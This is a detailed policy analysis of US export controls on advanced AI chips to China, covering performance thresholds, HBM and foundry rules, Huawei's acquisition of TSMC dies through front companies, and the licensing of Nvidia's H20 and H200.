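The new limits took effect on 17 November 2023. Eight days earlier, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that Nvidia already had samples of three chips that complied. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its density is below 3.2. Based on their reported specifications, the two smaller chips also fall just under a limit, the L20 with a density of about 3.1 and the L2 with a TPP of about 1,540.

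Nvidia made the H20 by reducing the number of working cores in the H100 design. It had no reason to reduce anything the rule didn't measure. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists the H20's memory bandwidth as 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's, and its link speed as 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 400 on the A800.

The 2023 test was effective against conventional training runs. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 2.7 years on 100,000 H20s, compared with 146 days on the same number of H100s.

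The H20 can, however, outperform the H100 at inference. With the same model of 70 billion one-byte weights, an H20 can read all the weights in 17.5 milliseconds, while an H100 needs 21. The H20's arithmetic takes about half a millisecond per user, so it is faster until about 44 users share each reading of the weights. It also has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which leaves 26 gigabytes for users' conversations instead of 10. Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage in language-model inference at more than 20%.

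The same strengths help the H20 with reinforcement learning. If an H100 runs at 10% of its peak while the model generates its attempts, it does about 99 trillion useful operations a second at 16 bits. An H20 would have to reach 67% of its own lower peak to match that, which is close to the practical ceiling. The H20 might fall somewhat short, but by far less than the factor of 6.7 that separates the two chips in conventional training.

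BIS had written the 2023 limits with training in mind, before developers were spending heavily on reinforcement learning. It eventually closed the gap by other means, controlling HBM and informing Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence.

### The B30A

Nvidia did not try to keep its next proposed chip for China, the B30A, under the threshold. According to press reports, it would have been half of a B300, the company's flagship, with one processor die instead of two and four stacks of HBM instead of eight. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) estimated its TPP at 30,000, nearly twice the H100's. Because its performance density was also above 5.92, the TPP limit was 1,600, and the B30A's estimated TPP was almost 19 times that.

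Selling it therefore required the government's permission. President Trump had suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, with "30% to 50%" taken off. But a chip with half the performance at half the price does little to restrict buyers, because they can order twice as many. Adamson and colleagues calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage* quotes RAND researcher Konstantin Pilz calling the idea a "drastic and unprecedented weakening of export controls".

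Adamson and colleagues also estimated that the B30A would have 2.2 times the TPP of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, and 25% more memory bandwidth. The TPP estimate seems to depend on 4-bit arithmetic. A B300 performs three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, according to a later report from the same think tank, Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, so the B300's TPP is 50% higher at 4 bits, and only the highest figure counts. At 8 bits, the B30A would have had a TPP of about 20,000 and perhaps one and a half times the speed of Huawei's chip. The later report found no evidence that anyone was yet training frontier models at 4 bits on a large scale. However, Huawei's chips are less reliable and their software is harder to fix, so the gap in real use could be wider than the specifications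 imply.

According to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*, the White House decided in November 2025 to block the chip's sale, and an official confirmed the decision. Nvidia had already sent samples to some Chinese customers and was still refining the design in case the policy changed.

### What to measure

Arithmetic speed is the natural starting point for a threshold because it largely determines how long a training run takes and every maker publishes it. A threshold can also measure links without repeating the problem with the 2022 rule, which exempted any chip with slow links, however fast its arithmetic. A rule could instead cover any chip above a modest arithmetic speed that has either fast links or fast memory. Such a rule would have covered the H20 in 2023. It would also cover more chips that companies use for scientific computing and other work unrelated to frontier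 models, which is the main argument for leaving link and memory speed out of the threshold.

Each extra property also adds a number that must be defined and can be disputed. For example, TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists Nvidia's H200 as having 13 times the computing performance of the H20. Its H200 figure of 3,958 trillion operations per second applies when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but its H20 figure does not include skipping. Measured the same way, the H200 has 6.7 times the performance of the H20. US rules count only the figure without skipping.

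BIS can also avoid numbers by writing to a company and naming the chips that need a licence. This is quick and gives the designer no threshold to work around. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. An exporter at Kendler's briefing said that Nvidia and AMD had announced such letters before the 2022 rule, while the companies that build their chips into servers had received none.

### Fixed or rising limits

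A fixed limit becomes stricter every year relative to the newest chips. In 2022 the limit of 4,800 was just below the A100's performance, and the B300 now performs at more than twelve times the limit. This tightening is desirable if the aim is the largest possible lead, as BIS said in 2022. A fixed limit also helps to stop the rival's computing power from growing.

As ordinary products get faster, some will cross a fixed limit. BIS tried to prevent this by exempting chips below 4,800 TPP that makers neither design nor market for data centres, but gaming chips can outgrow that exemption too. A fixed limit can also block sales of chips that the rival no longer needs. The estimates for the B30A imply a TPP of roughly 13,600 for Huawei's 910C, nearly three times the limit. Adamson and colleagues argue that Huawei can't make the 910C in large numbers, but if it could, refusing to sell China a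 weaker chip would achieve very little.

One alternative is a limit that rises with the technology. In August 2025, the House of Representatives' committee on China wrote to the Commerce Department about such a "rolling tech threshold". The limit could follow the best chip that Chinese factories produce in volume, so that American companies lose no sales that Huawei could fill. But every Chinese advance would loosen the American controls, and officials would have to estimate output that China has good reason to misreport.

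The compromise is a fixed threshold that officials revise often. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) cited press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year. Two years later, Adamson and colleagues were still using the 2023 limits.

### Limits on each chip or on the total

Buyers can make up for a limit on each chip's performance by using more chips, as Huawei does with its own weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips, about five times as many as Nvidia puts in a comparable rack. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* found that the larger number more than makes up for each chip having a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that how many chips China can accumulate matters far more than which kind it can buy.

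In Adamson and colleagues' forecasts for 2026, the American lead in new AI computing power depends heavily on how many chips are sold to China. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much as China. With B30A sales, the ratio would fall below 4, and if every American chip company sold comparable chips to China in large numbers, China would gain slightly more than the United States.

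A limit on total computing power is hard to design around, since splitting one chip into four smaller ones leaves the total unchanged. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set such limits for each company and country across much of the world. But they are much harder to enforce than a per-chip threshold. A seller can use a data sheet to check a chip against a threshold in minutes, whereas officials enforcing a total have to know what each buyer already owns, including anything it bought second-hand or through another company. They also need a common unit. If that unit were TPP, an H20 would count as less than a sixth of an H100, even when used for the inference work it does faster than the H100.

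A government that limits total chip sales still needs a per-chip threshold, if only to decide which sales to count. Once a government starts to license chips above its threshold, it also needs a limit on total sales, because the threshold alone no longer restricts anything.

### Narrow or broad coverage, and the signs of a mistake

BIS started with narrow coverage and later broadened it. The lower tier in the 2023 rule lets officials review chips just under the main limit before they ship, which a single threshold can't do. But companies complained to BIS that even the 2022 rule was too complex for most exporters to follow, and that cautious exporters would refuse legal sales. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products that the rule blocked.

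The first sign that a threshold is too loose comes quickly, when new chips appear with specifications just below it, as the H20 did before the 2023 limits took effect. A later sign is good models trained on those chips, but by then the chips are in China and revising the rule will not bring them back.

The signs that a threshold is too tight appear more slowly and are easier to miss. Officials approve nearly every application for some class of chip, or gaming and industrial products start to need licences. Nobody counts the sales that cautious companies turn down, because those sales never reach BIS.

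Falling sales are weak evidence for or against a threshold. The Decoder reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China dropped from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion in 2025. An effective control would cause a drop like that, but so would a needlessly strict one. Beijing was also telling Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's products at the time. The lost customers' next steps are better evidence. If they buy comparable chips at home in the quantities they wanted, the threshold is costing American companies sales without limiting China's computing power. If they ration their computing power instead, the threshold is denying them chips they can't yet replace.

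## Controlling memory, foundries and packaging

A performance threshold is useful only if the seller knows how the finished chip will perform, and foundries often don't. A foundry makes processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. Another company may add the memory and package the chip months later in another country. Huawei reportedly took advantage of this to get dies from TSMC that it could not legally have ordered. The United States now controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM), some packaging equipment and foundries' sales.

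### How dies and memory become one chip

Before packaging starts, the foundry tests each processor die with fine probes, cuts up the wafer and discards the dies that fail. The memory maker grinds its chips down to around 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hairs, and bonds eight or more of them on top of a base die that manages data traffic. TSMC also makes the silicon interposer. The H100's processor die and six memory stacks cover nearly 1,500 square millimetres of it, but a lithography machine can print no more than about 860 square millimetres at a time, so TSMC has to print the interposer in sections and make the wires meet at the joins.

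The packager then works through four steps:

1. Press the processor die and the stacks onto the interposer so that thousands of solder bumps, roughly 40 micrometres apart, meet their pads, and heat the assembly to join them.
2. Run liquid resin into the gaps and let it harden around the joints.
3. Grind the back of the interposer until its through-silicon vias appear, and add larger solder bumps there.
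4. Cut out the unit, solder it to a substrate, which is a small circuit board, and test it.

Packaging can fail in several ways. Silicon, resin and the substrate expand by different amounts when they heat up, so the assembly can bend and pull joints apart. A thinned memory die can crack. A bubble in the resin leaves some joints unsupported, and they may fail only after the chip has been running hot for months. The packager usually can't take a bad unit apart and reuse the good pieces, so one bad joint can waste a processor die and all its memory.

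These risks grow with the number of pieces. If each of the H100's seven pieces goes on correctly 99% of the time, 93% of units work. At 97% per piece, only 81% do. Huawei's Ascend 910C has ten pieces (two processor dies and eight memory stacks), so at the same success rates, 90% and 74% of units would work.

### What a die can do without its memory

An H100 die has about 50 megabytes of on-chip memory. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs 70 gigabytes, so the die could hold less than a thousandth of it. Reading all the weights once from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes 21 milliseconds, whereas reading them from the server's main memory, over a connection of about 64 gigabytes a second, would take 1.1 seconds.

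Training reuses each weight more often than answering a single user does, so it depends less on memory speed, but it needs far more memory. With a common training method, each weight takes up about 16 bytes, which hold the weight itself, its latest correction and a running record of past corrections. For the same model, that comes to 1.1 terabytes, all the memory of 14 H100s.

The owner of a bare die can't replace HBM with cheaper memory. The circuits along the die's edges are designed for HBM, which has 1,024 data lines per stack, while a graphics memory chip has 32. A designer can build a different processor around graphics memory, as Nvidia did with the L20, but the L20's memory bandwidth is only about 0.86 terabytes a second, a quarter of the H100's. Matching the H100 would take more than 50 graphics memory chips of that type, too many to fit around one die.

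### A weaker chokepoint than memory or lithography

Withholding packaging would therefore stop a rival from using dies it already has only if the rival couldn't package them itself, and Chinese companies can. JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian are among the world's largest OSATs, and Huawei already has its AI chips packaged on Chinese lines. Packaging has many more suppliers than lithography, where only ASML makes machines for the finest patterns, or HBM, which has three established suppliers and Chinese makers only beginning production. It also uses older and more widely available machines.

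Chinese interposers can have coarser wiring than TSMC's without much harm. TSMC's silicon interposers have wires and gaps about 0.4 micrometres wide, which allows 1,250 wires per millimetre in each layer. JCET has advertised wires and gaps of 2 micrometres, which allows 250. An HBM stack with 1,024 data lines along an edge of about 10 millimetres needs roughly 100 per millimetre, so either is dense enough, even with extra wires for power and shielding. TSMC also sells a version of CoWoS with wiring about as coarse as JCET's. The margin is smaller with HBM4, the newest generation, which has twice as many data lines.

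Yield is the bigger difference. Industry sources told CSIS in 2025 that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which corresponds to a success rate of about 97% for each of the ten pieces. TSMC doesn't publish its figure, but outsiders generally put it above 95% for the whole unit. If Huawei's packagers caught up, they would get about 27% more chips from the same dies and memory. That gain matters, but a packaging control that denies a rival a quarter of its chips is much weaker than a memory control that could deny it nearly all of them.

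### The December 2024 memory control

In December 2024, more than two years after the first chip controls, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to entry 3A090 as a separate item, 3A090.c, with its own measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes a second / area of the stack or package in square millimetres

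Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre needs a licence to go to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Each active HBM stack on an H100 delivers about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 6. The density is about 4 for the older HBM2E that Huawei uses and about 0.4 for a common graphics memory chip. Nvidia got the H800 under the limit for chips with a small redesign, but no memory maker could do the same with HBM, because a stack slow enough to pass would have lost most of its value.

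The control also covers stacks made in South Korea, through the foreign direct product rule. The one licence exception is for companies that send chips to China for packaging, and it covers slower HBM with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, which in practice means the HBM2 generation. The designer of the finished chip has to buy the memory directly, and the packager has to account for the stacks.

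The more important gap is in the control's definition, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated in January 2025. It excludes HBM already packaged with a logic chip if the combined unit's main function is processing. Without that exclusion, every product containing HBM would need a licence as memory, including network processors and chips below the performance threshold. But the exclusion also allowed Nvidia to keep supplying the H20, which contains HBM, to China until BIS restricted that chip too.

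BIS also tried to stop China from making HBM, by restricting American tools and staff at factories that produce advanced memory chips. The December rule first defined these as factories whose memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or whose chips stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Those figures came from an industry roadmap based on a theoretical model. Real chips of the generation BIS was targeting have larger cells, so the rule exempted factories it should have covered. Six weeks later BIS raised the cell-size limit to 0.0026 and lowered the density limit to 0.20. It also added a test of more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, which identifies memory made for stacking, whatever its cell size.

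By then Chinese buyers had had plenty of warning. Press reports in mid-2024 said Washington was considering an HBM control, and by August Huawei, Baidu and smaller companies were reportedly stockpiling Samsung's memory. BIS published the rule on 2 December but gave sellers until 31 December to comply with the HBM part. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million HBM stacks before the control, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

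A government can avoid part of this by enforcing a rule on the day it publishes it. BIS did so for parts of the December package, including new warning signs for sellers. But the extra four weeks for HBM probably mattered much less than the preceding months of leaks and negotiation. Those are hard to avoid when the main suppliers are in an allied country whose government expects to be consulted.

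### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

Huawei can use memory only if it also has processor dies. US rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs since 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with no official connection to Huawei. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but TSMC stopped supplying it, and BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

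Huawei reportedly obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC through front companies. Each 910C uses two dies, so at a 75% packaging yield they are enough for about 1.1 million chips. By TPP, those chips are equivalent to more than 800,000 H100s, over eight times the number in the 146-day example of a Grok 4-sized run. No one company would have had all of these chips, but very few smuggling operations could bring in as much computing power as these orders did.

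The dies needed about 11.6 million memory stacks, at four per die, close to the 13 million that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had stored. So both controls failed on the same batch of chips. If either had worked, Huawei's stock of the other component would have been worth far less.

TSMC's mistake was fairly easy to make. A foundry receives a design file and a customer's description, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the file closely. Estimating a chip's performance from the file is also difficult. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold, and that a customer could order a die just below 50 billion and have a packager build it into something bigger. BIS didn't mention Huawei in its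 explanation, but it described customers who used shell companies and misstated what their chips could do.

### The foundry rule as a decision procedure

The January 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. BIS no longer lets a foundry rely on the word of whoever placed the order. The foundry has to start from the presumption that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and the presumption stands until someone BIS trusts has shown otherwise. A foundry or OSAT that wants to ship a chip under the original version of the rule goes through these questions:

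| Step | Question | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the foundry make this logic chip with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with three-dimensional transistors? | Presume that it is an upper-tier data-centre chip and go on. If no, the ordinary rules apply |
| 2 | Is the designer on BIS's approved list? | The designer's data sheet can show that the chip is not controlled |
| 3 | Is the designer authorised? | The data sheet counts here too, but the foundry must report the sales to BIS |
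| 4 | Is the foundry packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries? | The foundry can attest that the transistor count is below the limit |
| 5 | Is an approved OSAT packaging it? | The OSAT can give the same attestation |
| 6 | None of these? | Treat the chip as controlled and apply for any licence it needs |

The approved list began with 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Companies that BIS hasn't yet vetted can be authorised temporarily. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country on BIS's A:1 or A:5 lists, which consist mostly of allies, and neither the company nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The 24 approved OSATs include ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. Companies with a Chinese parent can't join either approved list because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

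The limit is 30 billion transistors across all the dies in the finished package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no higher figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting slip. BIS chose these tests because a foundry knows which process it used and can check the number of transistors with the packager. To get a quick count, the company multiplies the die's area by the process's maximum number of transistors per square millimetre. This overstates the true number, so a die that passes is below the limit. If a die fails narrowly, the company can use design software to count the transistors in the design file.

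A foundry with authorised customers must report to BIS every quarter, naming each designer and listing the products and quantities sold. The report also includes a questionnaire covering matters such as whether a freight company appears as the final destination or whether the customer seems to be overpaying. The first report covered sales from 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due on 31 May, so BIS could learn of a sale four months after it happened. That is too late to stop the first shipment, but a new company that suddenly orders hundreds of thousands of large dies should attract attention before it has received 2.9 million of them.

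### One chip through the procedure

Suppose a locally owned start-up in Malaysia designs a chip for running language models. The die measures 300 square millimetres, and the start-up wants TSMC to make it with a process that fits up to 90 million transistors per square millimetre. The chip will have two HBM stacks and perform 250 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

The process is finer than 16 nanometres, so TSMC has to presume that the chip is controlled. The start-up isn't on the approved list, and it can't be authorised because Malaysia is on neither of the two country lists. But the transistor count is at most 300 × 90 million, or 27 billion. Under the original rule, TSMC could have removed the presumption by packaging the chip in Taiwan and attesting to that count, or ASE could have done so as an approved OSAT.

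Yet this chip is controlled, because its TPP of 2,000 and performance density of 6.7 put it in the upper tier. Removing the presumption doesn't change the chip's legal status, so an honest start-up would still declare it, but a dishonest one could claim a TPP of 1,500 and TSMC would no longer have to assume that the claim was false.

The same problem affects much better chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. Splitting it into four, which the performance-density limit was meant to prevent, would give chips with 20 billion each, well below the transistor limit. BIS said that a chip below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is true of the chips companies normally make, but less so of chips designed to stay below it.

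### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, removes some of these routes depending on where the designer is. According to a South Korean newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), attestations from the foundry and the OSAT no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country that already faced chip licensing, such as China or Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips that stay below the transistor limit.

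| The example chip | Original rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian designer | Foundry or approved OSAT attests to 27 billion transistors | Presumption stands unless BIS approves the designer |
| Malaysian designer with a Chinese parent | Same attestation possible | Presumption stands, and BIS can't approve the designer |
| Unlisted German designer that agrees to reporting | Data sheet, with quarterly reports | Same, until the temporary status ends |
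| Malaysian designer, die twice as large | Presumption stands | Presumption stands unless BIS approves the designer |

Read literally, the change applies well beyond AI. A Chinese company can't become approved or authorised, and it can no longer use the transistor test. A foundry therefore has to treat any chip designed by such a company as a controlled data-centre chip if it is made at 16 nanometres or finer, even if it is a small chip for a phone or car. Xiaomi's first flagship phone processor, which TSMC made in 2025, has 19 billion transistors and would have passed the old test. BIS may well license such chips, but it would have to process the applications while the designers wait.

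The rule also affects companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, because Israel is on neither list of countries whose designers can be authorised. The law firm reads the rule as requiring a licence anywhere in the world when a foundry or OSAT transfers certain advanced chips for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Six South Korean companies on the approved OSAT list keep their status, but 이 reports concern that they and Samsung's foundry will suffer, because small designers without approved status had been the main users of the attestation route.

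Designers with temporary authorisation originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status. A week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After the deadline, only companies that have applied keep the status, and they lose it 180 days after applying. Read literally, this rule disadvantages early applicants. A designer that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting for an answer would lose its status at the start of 2027, while one that applies on 31 December would keep it until the end of June 2027.

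Starting the 180 days at the deadline for everyone would be a sensible next step. BIS could also exempt very small chips from the presumption, regardless of who designs them, since a die with 2 billion transistors is of little use in a training cluster. Neither change would reopen the route that Huawei used.

### Tongfu and AMD

These rules have little effect on knowledge already in China. In 2016 Tongfu bought 85% of AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, and it reportedly holds a licence to AMD packaging technology. It has packaged AMD's processors ever since, and AMD provides about half of its revenue. Tongfu also reportedly worked with CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, on the first Chinese HBM samples.

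The foundry rule allows this relationship to continue. Tongfu can't become an approved OSAT, even through its Malaysian plant, because its parent is Chinese. But AMD is an approved designer, so its own data sheet is enough to show that an ordinary processor isn't controlled, whoever packages it. Tongfu therefore keeps getting practice on complex multi-die chips, and it can use what it learns for other customers.

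The licence may be less valuable than it appears. AMD relies on TSMC to package its own AI accelerators, so packaging AMD's ordinary processors doesn't give Tongfu TSMC's skill at joining large dies to HBM. But Tongfu still learns a lot from that work about bonding, warping and testing, and Huawei's packagers have shown that a Chinese line can produce usable AI chips without matching TSMC.

BIS could put Tongfu on the Entity List. That would cut off much of Tongfu's revenue and its access to American tools, but it would also force AMD to move a large part of its packaging elsewhere at short notice and free Tongfu's engineers and machines for Chinese customers. The threat of a listing is probably more useful than a listing, because Tongfu has a lot to lose as long as it keeps AMD's business.

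### Memory removed from other products

The exclusion for packaged chips gives buyers a reason to import HBM inside something else. SemiAnalysis described a route in which Taiwanese companies joined HBM2E to a cheap 16-nanometre logic die and shipped the package to China. It said the packager used weak solder that melts at a low temperature, so that the buyer could easily remove the memory. The transistor test wouldn't catch such a die because, at about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, even the largest die that a lithography machine can print at 16 nanometres has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

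Removing HBM from a normal product is much harder. Resin holds the stack firmly, the heat used to remove it can damage it, and the buyer then has to clean the contacts, test the memory and reattach it. Salvage from ordinary chips is therefore unlikely to supply a large programme. The main risk comes from packages built to be taken apart. BIS already has grounds to stop those, because processing is not the main function of a chip whose processor nobody intends to use.

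The volume of memory needed should also make such a scheme noticeable. Supplying 100,000 910Cs would take 800,000 stacks, or 400,000 packages with two stacks each, and the company selling those packages would have no obvious customers for so many weak processors. A memory maker that asks what its HBM is going into has a good chance of noticing. The memory control would be stronger if BIS set a minimum amount of processing for each stack of HBM in a package, instead of relying on arguments about the package's main function.

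### Packaging tools that remain available

Making HBM and interposers requires cutting deep, narrow holes for the through-silicon vias. In its January 2025 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls etching machines designed for this if they cut silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute, vary the depth by no more than 2% across the wafer, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Another item covers etchers with a system for detecting when the vias appear at the back of the wafer, subject to several conditions.

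This repeats the weakness of the 2022 chip threshold, since a machine that misses one condition is not controlled. Cutting a hole 50 micrometres deep takes a little over 7 minutes at 7 micrometres a minute and 10 minutes at 5. A factory that buys the slower machines needs about 40% more of them for the same output, which raises its costs but isn't much of a barrier. Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC also sell their own etchers for these holes. These items cover only etching, while a packaging line also needs grinding, plating and bonding machines, many of which come from Japan, Europe and other parts of Asia.

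The December 2024 rule extends American jurisdiction to certain machines made abroad if they contain even one chip made with American technology, as almost all modern machines do. But the rule covers only the types of equipment that BIS lists, and each addition to the list hurts suppliers in allied countries that also sell the same machines to ordinary packagers. A wide ban on bonding machines would affect makers of phone and car chips long before it stopped the production of AI chips, because Huawei needs only a small number of machines for its volumes.

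Supporters of the tool controls can answer that slower machines and lower yields add up, and that a Chinese memory maker has to solve every step at once. This is a good argument for HBM, because one bad layer spoils a whole stack, but a weaker one for interposer packaging, which Chinese companies already do in volume. For packaging, the approved OSATs outside China are more useful to BIS as inspectors. A packager handles the finished product and can count its dies and memory stacks, which the foundry can't do if it ships the dies unpackaged.

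## Deciding which weaker or older chips to license for sale

Sellers need a licence to export a controlled chip, so officials have to decide which sales to approve. Selling China a weaker or older chip earns money and may take customers from Huawei, but it also adds to China's computing power, which the controls are supposed to limit. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and of the much faster H200 a few months later, but the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out.

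### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 threshold, so at first it could sell the chip without a licence. It reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Critics wanted the sales stopped because the chip was so good at inference. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress urged BIS to use its existing rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers.

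In April 2025 the government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell certain chips to China (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025). Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge as a result (dpa-AFX, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). Three months later the administration reversed its policy (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

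John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected to the decision to resume H20 sales. He argued that officials should compare the H20 with the best chip China can make in volume, rather than with Nvidia's best as they were doing, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He also cited reports that Tencent had trained a language model on H20s, probably with a cluster big enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules. The threshold is 200,000 trillion operations a second at 32 bits, and an H20 performs about 44 trillion, so roughly 4,500 of them are enough.

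In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. At the end of that month, Nvidia said the government had not published a rule for collecting the money.

There was soon very little to collect. In August, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and to explain any decision to buy Nvidia chips over Chinese ones. The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025) reports that in September they ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying and testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. They cited concerns about hidden tracking features and long-term dependence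 on foreign technology. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s but stopped production and left the dies at a packaging company. Its H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, roughly 1% of the April figure.

Those 700,000 chips would have helped Chinese companies far more with inference than with conventional training. Together, they have the arithmetic speed of about 105,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 836,000.

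### The conditions on the H200

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes a second. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government got 25% of the sales revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security published most of the conditions a month later.

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, only just qualifies, and BIS probably set the limits to include it. BIS's earlier published thresholds for processors did not take memory into account.

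The volume cap limits a model's exports to China and Macau to half the number US customers have received since it went on sale. The cap is therefore loosest for older chips that have sold well in the US. To send China 600,000 H200s, Nvidia must have supplied at least 1.2 million to US customers. A chip made only for China can't qualify because it has no US sales, so the cap would have ruled out the B30A regardless of its speed.

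Exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American customers. Nvidia could do that fairly easily while it was selling from stock. It had about 700,000 H200s in December 2025, according to *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* on ServerNews, a Russian site relaying Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* reports that Nvidia restarted production for China in March 2026. That made the promise harder to keep, because each new H200 needs six stacks of HBM, which American buyers also want.

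A sample from every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory. The lenient policy covers only US exports, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff that Trump imposed in a separate proclamation. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) explains that chips for American data centres are exempt and that importers get no refund on chips they re-export. The government therefore collects its share without formally taxing an export. At the $27,000 per chip that ServerNews reports, the tariff is as much as $6,750.

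The last set of conditions requires the buyer to screen its users, describe its physical security and name any remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and forbids military use. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing an open model it had trained on H200s in its cloud, but BIS has no obvious way to tell which chips a model was trained on. Gibson Dunn expected only a handful of companies to manage the paperwork, and warned that Chinese law might prevent buyers from handing over their customer lists.

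### From approval to delivery

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports these figures from licence data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

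Each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to sources cited in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). But the limit seems to have applied to each supplier separately. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia had approval to ship 75,000 chips to Tencent, while AMD had approval to ship a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary. ByteDance had the same arrangement. If so, the limit is weak, because a buyer can double it by ordering from a second company.

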